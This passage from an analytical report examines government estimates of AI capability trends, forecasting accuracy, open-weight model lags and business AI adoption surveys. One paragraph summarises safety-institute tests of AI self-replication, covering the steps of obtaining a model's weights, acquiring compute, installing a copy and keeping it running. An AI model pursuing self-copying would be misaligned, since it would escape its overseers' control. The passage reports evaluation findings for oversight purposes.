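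UK AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks has already fallen, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the pace could increase again. If its estimate of a twofold speed-up held for the best models generally, a doubling time of four months would become two, and an eight-month-old finding would be too low by a factor of 16. That is far from certain, because METR says Anthropic's index may exaggerate the real improvement.

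The cause of any speed-up is also in dispute. METR thinks that most of it comes from using AI in research, while Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. The cause matters to an agency trying to keep up mainly because a speed-up that depends on spending might end when the money runs out.

Annual reports become the most outdated because people keep using them until the next edition. If a report's evidence is three months old at publication, that evidence will be 15 months old just before the next edition a year later. For a capability that doubles every four months, the report's estimate would be too low by a factor of 1.7 at publication and 13.5 by the end of the year. Eliminating the three months of preparation would still leave a factor of 8 at the end of the year, whereas keeping them but publishing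 quarterly would limit the factor to 2.8. Publishing more often therefore helps more than writing faster, at least for capabilities improving this quickly. The interim updates to the International AI Safety Report are a step toward this, though each update helps only with the subjects it covers.

Readers can try to adjust for a report's age, but the only growth rate they have may be outdated too. An official who read the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2026 and applied its eight-month doubling time for hacking tasks would multiply the old time horizon by 2.8. Under the February estimate, the right factor would be 5.9.

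## How accurate have official estimates and forecasts been?

UK AISI replaced its estimate of an eight-month doubling time for hacking tasks within about three months. The public first saw the eight-month figure in December 2025 and didn't learn of the new one until May 2026. The institute has since published both numbers and much of its reasoning, so outsiders can see how the estimate changed. Few other official estimates come with that much detail, and many government forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong.

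### Three readings of the hacking trend

In the November 2025 estimate, the length of hacking tasks that models could manage doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The published chart ran from early 2023, when models could manage tasks of less than ten minutes, to mid-2025, when they could manage tasks of over an hour. In February 2026, AISI fitted a curve to the best models since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in late 2024. This gave a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability.

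Some of that drop probably comes from the later starting date. Suppose, with invented figures, that time horizons doubled every 10 months for 20 months and then every 5 months for another 10. That makes four doublings in 30 months, or one every 7.5 months on average. Counting only the last 10 months would give a doubling time of 5 months, even though the models were the same. AISI describes its revision as an acceleration, but doesn't say how much came from new models and how much from leaving out the slower years. The task lengths may also have changed, because the 2025 chart relied on experts' guesses about how long each task takes a person, whereas by May AISI had timed people on some of the tasks.

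In the body of its report, the AI Security Institute described its original estimate of eight months as an upper bound, so a doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't contradict it. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, omits that caveat and gives the doubling time as roughly eight months. The release also says expert-level hacking tasks need "up to 10 years of experience", whereas the institute wrote that they typically need more than ten.

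By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both the eight-month and 4.7-month doubling trends. AISI didn't publish a third doubling time, because its curves are based on few models and it couldn't tell whether these two had started a faster trend.

METR's software tasks gave a partial check. AISI calculated that the 80% time horizon on those tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 excluding Mythos Preview, and every 4 months including it. Adding one model to the end of a series has only a limited effect on a fitted curve, but this looks more like a continuing trend than a sudden break, at least for software.

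AISI was right not to fit a new curve to two models it could barely measure. But officials still needed an estimate to work with, and a doubling time of eight months was clearly too slow by then. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. It later estimated about 2 hours for the best models, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That increase is 2.9 doublings, which would have taken until September 2027 at eight months each, or until November 2026 at 4.7 months. The faster estimate was much closer, although this is a rough test because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its day and AISI had changed its fitting method.

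### Grading the forecasts of 2023

British officials published several papers on the future of AI around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is the easiest to grade because it has a deadline and a table that assigns probabilities to terms such as "unlikely" (25–35%) and "highly unlikely" (10–20%). The last row of the table below comes from *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the same summit. All the grades are this report's own.

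| Forecast from 2023 | Stated probability | What followed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source models will improve | 95–100% | They improved quickly | Right |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the best commercial ones by 2025 | 10–20% | They were still months behind | Right |
| AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | 25–35% | It had not | Right |
| The pace of AI development will slow in the period to 2025 | 25–35% | Progress on hacking tasks sped up | Right |
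| Governments will lack full insight into companies' progress | 80–90% | They did lack it | Right, but almost impossible to get wrong |
| Risks to political systems will become as significant as digital risks by 2025 | none | Little sign of it in UK AISI's research on voters | Doubtful |
| Criminals will be "less likely" to create novel malware with AI | none | No agreed count exists | Can't be graded |
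| AI systems may carry out cyberattacks by themselves | none, and no date | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Happened, but "may" could not have been wrong |

The first five can also be given a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The five forecasts score 0.045 if $p_i$ is the midpoint of each forecast's range.

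That is very good, but the questions were fairly easy. Few people in 2023 expected open-source models to get worse or governments to see everything inside private companies. The hardest question was about hacking, and that forecast came close to being wrong. A model first completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in April 2026, a few months after the deadline. If the deadline had been that month and a generous grader had counted this as full automation, the average would have risen to 0.125. The forecast about open-source models was right by a wider margin. UK AISI later found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind on hacking.

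The forecasts also left out how large the changes would be. The 2023 forecast that progress was unlikely to slow was correct, but an official reading it couldn't have worked out whether models in 2025 would handle ten-minute tasks or ten-hour ones. In the *Frontier AI* paper, the UK government described the AI agents of the time as struggling with most tasks and often getting stuck in loops. It has so far been right to expect rapid progress "for several years" and to say that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities would appear.

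The third paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), was more specific about which abilities to expect. It listed better mathematics and data analysis and the use of more kinds of input, such as images, and suggested that future models might be able to tell a test from ordinary use. All of these have since appeared. The list was therefore good, but the paper gave no dates and mostly said these things were "expected by some" or "could" happen, which is too vague to count as a good forecast.

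### Scenarios for 2030

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), published by the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, describes five possible futures and scores each from 1 to 5 on capability. Two score 5, and the lowest, "AI Disappoints", scores 1. In that scenario, AI improves more slowly than many people expected and investors lose interest.

The office says its scenarios are not predictions. It also left out any action by the British government, so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies. For both reasons, a mismatch with reality in 2030 would not prove the scenarios wrong. One forecast in the paper can already be checked. It was that a few large technology companies would probably dominate frontier AI over the next few years, and they have.

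The earlier scenario "AI Disappoints" could still prove right about 2030, but developments so far have gone against it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it and the rest of its set in June 2026 because capabilities, investment and adoption had all grown so much. In the two slowest of the five new scenarios, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the middle two, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the fastest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

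Testing a policy against five possible futures is sensible, since a plan that works in only one of them is probably bad. The method is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on each risk. The original set of futures was also slow to appear. The text is dated January 2024, but the office didn't publish it until April 2025, and it was replaced 14 months later.

### What the international reviewers said

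The *International AI Safety Report* mainly summarises other people's work, so it makes few forecasts of its own. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page. The January 2025 edition reported that experts variously thought AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. This was an accurate account of the debate, but no outcome could have contradicted it.

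The same edition shows how quickly a careful review can fall behind. The writers finished in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about o3 before publication, so readers knew that the rest of the text, which still described the weaker models, was out of date.

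The reviewers have since published shorter updates between the annual editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The second key update, published in November 2025, lists eight UK AISI staff in its secretariat. Agreement between the report and the institute, for example that models outperform people with PhDs on some science questions, is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

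### Expert panels

Officials often ask outside experts what to expect, and the answers can be too broad to use. The UK government consulted more than 50 experts for its 2023 paper on future risks. They estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, would arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. The year 2025 passed without agreement that AGI had arrived. The paper warned that many of the people who predicted AGI would come soon had a commercial interest in AI.

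The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions of experts and people with a strong forecasting record. Their median forecast for the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, was 14%, but the best result on one problem set reached 33%.

A single miss doesn't show that the panel is biased, because even a perfect forecaster's median will be too low about half the time, and one problem set may be easier than the others. But this miss fits an older pattern. In its 2023 security assessment, the UK government said that progress in generative AI had "greatly outpaced expert expectations" since 2020. The *Frontier AI* paper also reported that AI had beaten expert predictions in many areas, but had fallen short of them in others. Officials who use a panel's median as their central estimate should probably also plan for faster progress on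 tests than the median, without assuming the same for every real-world effect.

The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. It is too early to score that forecast. The result will depend on the token budget as well as the models, so anyone scoring the forecast will have to use the tasks and limits the forecasters had in mind.

### Estimates that were too high

Some errors have made AI look more capable or more dangerous than it was. METR's correction in March 2026 reduced its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction turns a 10-hour horizon into 8 hours, a difference of a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months.

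A reduction of up to 20% in a model's estimated time horizon is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, and it barely changes the trend. If the newest model's estimate fell by the full 20% and the oldest model's stayed the same, a doubling time of 89 days measured over two years would become about 93 days. Still, many governments and companies rely on METR's numbers, so a mistake in them can spread to several official documents at once.

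In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science says that METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase implies a doubling roughly every three months, faster than the 4.7 months AISI had found for hacking. The office doesn't calculate a rate itself, and it warns that the tasks are narrow. Any rate calculated from those two points also depends heavily on the 12-hour figure, which is very uncertain.

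The self-replication results are easier to misread. The AI Security Institute's summary says that success rates in its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the main text adds that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests cover four stages: obtaining a copy of the model's parameters, obtaining computing power, installing the copy and keeping it running. A model with an independent 60% chance at each stage would complete all four only 13% of the time, even before allowing for detection. The true figure could be lower, since models did worst at the later stages. The institute had also seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

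The government's press release also went further than the evidence on biology, saying that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they once could not have done. The institute has mentioned internal studies along these lines but has given no figures, and the novice trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit on its main outcome.

Evidence so far also gives limited support to warnings about AI's effect on politics. The 2023 assessment forecast that AI would increase the scale and persuasiveness of disinformation and damage public trust. The AI Security Institute later surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with AI were about as well informed afterwards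 as people who searched the internet. Both groups believed more true claims and fewer false ones than before.

This is good evidence about people looking for information, but weaker evidence about people targeted with deliberate lies. The institute notes that other studies disagree. It also found that larger models were more persuasive and that some methods that increased persuasiveness reduced accuracy, so the warning may have been early rather than wrong.

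A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. If officials warn about a weakness and companies fix it in time to prevent an attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. Few of the published forecasts include a prediction of what would happen if nobody responded, so graders can't easily tell a mistaken warning from a successful one.

### Forecasts that nobody can grade

The public record includes only the estimates that governments chose to publish. None of CAISI's assessments since June 2026 are public, and the US benchmark for hacking ability is classified. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves out models' names, so outsiders can't check its results for a particular model against anyone else's.

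Selective publication can make forecasters look better than they are. Suppose an agency makes 20 forecasts and gets 12 right. If it publishes ten of the right ones and only two of the wrong ones, the public sees a success rate of 83% instead of 60%. An agency can do this without meaning to mislead, for example by dropping drafts that events have made outdated.

Secrecy can also bias the public picture of AI itself, in either direction. Officials are more likely to classify a finding that a model is dangerous, which would make the published record too reassuring. But they may also see little reason to publish a test that found nothing alarming, which would make the record too worrying. The February revision is one case where the direction is known. For about three months, the public was using a doubling time that the government's own testers had already found to be too long.

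## How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models, and why do official answers differ?

Several bodies published estimates in 2026 of how far the best Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones. They usually measure this lag in time, so a model released today that performs like an American model from eight months ago is eight months behind. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, range from about two months on tests DeepSeek chose to about eight months on tests the US government chose.

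Officials care about the lag because it shows how long they have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can't monitor or block people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so companies need to fix their security weaknesses before open models catch up with today's closed ones.

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI and Epoch AI compare open models with closed ones. The distinction matters little in practice because the leading open models are Chinese.

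### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it used a method based on item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people. The theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

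$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. This is the same logistic curve that UK AISI fits to find a time horizon. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It weighted domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain.

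CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difficulty of the task cancels out when comparing two models, so

$$\frac{\text{GPT-5.5's odds}}{\text{DeepSeek's odds}} = 10^{(1260-800)/400} \approx 14$$

Suppose GPT-5.5 solves a certain task 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. DeepSeek's odds would be 9/14, or about 0.64 to 1, so it would solve the task about 39% of the time. (CAISI's May report rounds the scale to a factor of three for every 200 points. That gives a ratio of 12.5 and a success rate of 42%.)

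To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It fits one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it beat every earlier model from its own country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, about eight months. Comparing individual models gives the same answer, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

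The statistical error in this estimate is small compared with the effect of the choice of tests, which can change the answer by months. CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks of progress.

### Three tests produce most of the gap

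These are CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
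| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 most in hacking, in PortBench, which has a model rewrite a program in another programming language, and in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. With each domain weighted equally, the average gap is 20 percentage points, and these three tests account for almost 18 of them. They also carry half the weight in that average. ARC-AGI-2 alone carries a fifth, because it is the only test in its domain.

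On the science and mathematics tests, DeepSeek roughly matches Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old at the time. This is weaker evidence of parity than it looks, because all three models score above 90% on the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for differences to show.

The table also shows a limit of the statistical model, which assumes that two AI models' odds of success differ by the same factor on every task. Opus 4.6 has 199 points more than DeepSeek overall, so its odds should be about three times as good on each task. Opus scored 92% on OTIS-AIME-2025, so DeepSeek should have scored roughly 79%, but it scored 97%. CAISI says it chose this version of the theory because it is simple and predicts well. But one number can't describe a model that is nearly level on exam questions and far behind on long programming and hacking tasks.

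### Is the eight-month figure fair?

DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in that report, while CAISI says it committed to its own set in advance and did not select tests by their results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

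Committing to tests in advance stops an agency from dropping those on which a Chinese model did well, but the agency could still choose tests on which it already expects Chinese models to do badly. There is no evidence that CAISI did this, but its announcement alone isn't enough to rule it out.

A more specific weakness is the hacking score, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the 285 tasks and used item response theory to estimate the result for the whole set. The largest gap in the table therefore depends on an incomplete test. Britain's AISI provides some support for the gap, since it found DeepSeek comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks, which also puts DeepSeek below Opus 4.6.

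CAISI also scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the organisation that runs it. According to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML coding test, the official scores were about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, both around six points higher than CAISI's. CAISI's scoring therefore doesn't seem to inflate the American models' scores, but without an official score for DeepSeek, the effect on the gap is unknown.

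Critics have also questioned CAISI's motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the possibility that CAISI has a political agenda and pointed out that Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant gap, not a growing one. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and evaluating Chinese models is one of its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan. When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

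That report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It gave no lag in months, but the pattern was similar. A table in CAISI (2025) that also covers the DeepSeek results shows GPT-5 ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 by less than one percentage point on MMLU-Pro, a public test of general knowledge, and by more than 33 points on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. CAISI's cost findings have since become more favourable to China. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, and its decision to publish that result suggests it is not interested only in promoting American products.

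*How far behind are open models?* provides the best outside evidence on how the choice of tests affects the measured gap. It compared when closed and open models first reached the same scores on 17 benchmarks, making about 110 comparisons in all. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI's figure is therefore about what one would expect if private tests produced much of the gap it measured.

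Developers of open models may be training more heavily on public test questions or very similar tasks. If so, private test results are the better guide to real ability. But the gap measured on private tests could also be too large. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those companies may run the models slightly worse than the developer would. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek on servers it controlled.

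### Why Epoch AI gets four months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind since January. It had earlier estimated an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Much of the apparent conflict with CAISI's estimate comes from how the two organizations measure the lag.

Epoch and CAISI found similar gaps in capability. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found a Chinese model at the level of GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the newest American model. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 more than eight months apart.

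Epoch estimates a shorter lag partly because it starts counting later. CAISI counts from the release of the model that had the same level of ability, while Epoch counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. For example, Epoch gives the open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro's, assuming that was the first closed model to score higher.

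Epoch's method also favors open models when scores are uncertain. Epoch resamples its benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up if that model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. Noisier data make the lag look shorter because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

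Some of the disagreement is real. Epoch AI relies mainly on public benchmarks and says its estimate may be too low for that reason. It also leaves out closed models without enough public results, including some that developers have chosen not to release. The gap varies by skill even within Epoch's own tests. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

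### One model, several lags

In July 2026, American and British testers both reported on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. Their results let readers compare estimates for the same model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The British institute matched it to closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index and measured the lag from the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

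| Model | Basis for the comparison | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | American tests, five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | British short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | about 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
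| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's claim about coding | between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | American tests, four domains | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | American hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

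The two governments agree closely when they measure the same thing. Both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on hacking, using largely separate sets of tasks. The British estimate ranges from four to seven months because short tasks and a long attack gave different results. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer cyber ranges (simulated networks to attack) than short tasks. A model might stall in a long attack because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of its plan, and the number of steps it completes doesn't show which.

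A change of tests probably explains part of the drop in CAISI's overall figure, from eight months in May to six in July. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of the July calculation and added a new hacking test. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the hacking tasks, but on the seven other tests that both models took, they scored within about two percentage points of each other. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December.

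All these comparisons also leave out price. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts would make up for some lack of ability, but only on attacks that DeepSeek can complete at least occasionally.

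The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) says that GLM-5.2 ranks among the top open-source models in "international comprehensive tests". This praise relies on other people's results and compares GLM-5.2 with other open models, so it is little help in estimating how far the model is behind the closed American ones.

### How soon will open models match today's best?

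The lags in the table are measured back from a new open model to an older closed one. Defenders would rather know how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, and past lags are only a rough guide to that. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, days before Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was due to become an open-weight model, UK AISI and CAISI reported early results from a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. Leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks,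 while the best models did so in 20 on average. This report and the one on GLM-5.2 were exceptions to the halt on publishing that the White House had ordered in June.

The institutes did not give the lag in months, and the results for "The Last Ones" show why that would have been difficult. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months old. But it also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

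A lag also grows every day until the next open model comes out. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by late November, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, and thought it might be as long as nine. It also cites a September estimate of three to six months from Mozilla.

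In the same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reached a more alarming conclusion in a joint report. They said it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's claim in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That developer competes with Z.ai. The committees also cited a more limited government finding, in which NIST identified the model as the best open-weight model at hacking so far.

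Even if the developer is right, the lag was about five months, which is within the British range from July. The committees' evidence suggests that by September anyone could download a model with an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, but it doesn't show that the lag had disappeared. A five-month lag was much less worrying when the best models of five months earlier could not complete an attack.

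## How do governments estimate how widely AI is used?

To estimate how many people use AI models and what they use them for, officials mostly rely on questionnaires that statistical offices send to businesses, since hacking tests don't measure use. The best known is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included questions about AI since September 2023.

### How the Census Bureau asks

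The bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the form once every 12 weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10% for the winter of 2025–26. Each round in late 2025 drew about 20,000 responses, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

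With that many answers, luck in who gets the form matters little. For a share of 20%, it adds an error of roughly half a percentage point either way, before any allowance for weighting. The 90% who don't reply are a bigger worry. If $r$ is the response rate, $p_R$ the share of respondents using AI and $p_N$ the share among everyone else, the true share is

$$p = r\,p_R + (1-r)\,p_N$$

If 10% of firms respond to a survey, and 20% of those use AI but only 15% of the firms that don't respond do (the 15% is invented), the true share is 15.5%, not 20%. Statisticians can reduce this error by weighting the answers by firm size and industry. Weighting doesn't help if, among similar firms, owners who like AI are more likely to respond.

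The U.S. Census Bureau publishes its headline results quickly. It collected one round of answers from 5 to 18 October 2026 and published it on 22 October (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Answers to more detailed questions take longer to publish. The bureau ran a supplement on AI, covering 15 business functions such as marketing and human resources, from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 and published the answers on 7 May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

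The bureau's larger Annual Business Survey is much slower. Its 2023 round asked about AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the bureau released the results in autumn 2024 (Goldschlag, 2026, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the most detailed federal data on business use of AI available in late 2024 covered a period almost entirely before its release.

### The jump from 10% to 17%

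Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions".

| Date | Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
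| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | about 22% |
| October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September 2025 and yes in November without changing anything it did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) treats the change in wording as a natural experiment and attributes the jump to it. Real growth can't have contributed much, because Allen found that the share had risen by 3.9 points in a year on the old question, and at that rate it would rise by well under one point in two months.

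Measured AI use grew 2.7-fold on the old question and 1.4-fold on the new one. Multiplying those gives growth of about 3.8-fold between September 2023 and October 2026, assuming the two kinds of use grow at similar rates. Joining the two series into one line would give 6.6-fold, because it would count the jump caused by the new wording as growth. The error would be larger in some industries than in others, since the new wording raised the measured share by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

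The old question misled people in the other direction too. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling at the largest companies. Two months later, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the same survey to argue that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy". Measured by the broader question, the share of companies with at least 250 employees that used AI then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. The earlier dip may have been real for AI in production, but it was a poor predictor of large companies' later AI use.

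The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Businesses now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", on a form with different examples and a note explaining the old name. In the first results, the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

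The new name is the obvious explanation for the confusion, though nobody has shown that it was the cause. The confusion makes the trend hard to interpret. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so whether adoption rose or fell that fortnight depends on how one counts the respondents who didn't know.

### Europe and Britain

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates an annual survey in 32 countries of firms with at least ten employees. The survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and a firm counts as an AI user if it uses any of them for any business purpose.

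The wording of a survey question can reverse a comparison between Europe and the United States. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with about 4% in the EU. But about five times as many European firms, or roughly 20%, used AI for any purpose. Comparing that 20% with the American 7% would suggest that Europe was well ahead, although surveys of workers find more use in the United States.

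The St. Louis Fed economists used the European ratio to predict that 34% of American firms would report using AI if asked about any purpose. When the Census Bureau did ask, 17% said they used it. The economists suspect the list of eight technologies explains part of the difference, since a manager who wouldn't describe the company's software as AI may still recognise speech recognition on a list. Leaving out the smallest firms made little difference. The prediction was too far off for a simple multiplier to be a reliable way to convert American figures into European ones.

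Britain's Office for National Statistics asks businesses about AI, including particular technologies, in its fortnightly Business Insights and Conditions Survey. This approach is closer to Eurostat's than to the single American question, and has the advantage of producing results much more often than once a year.

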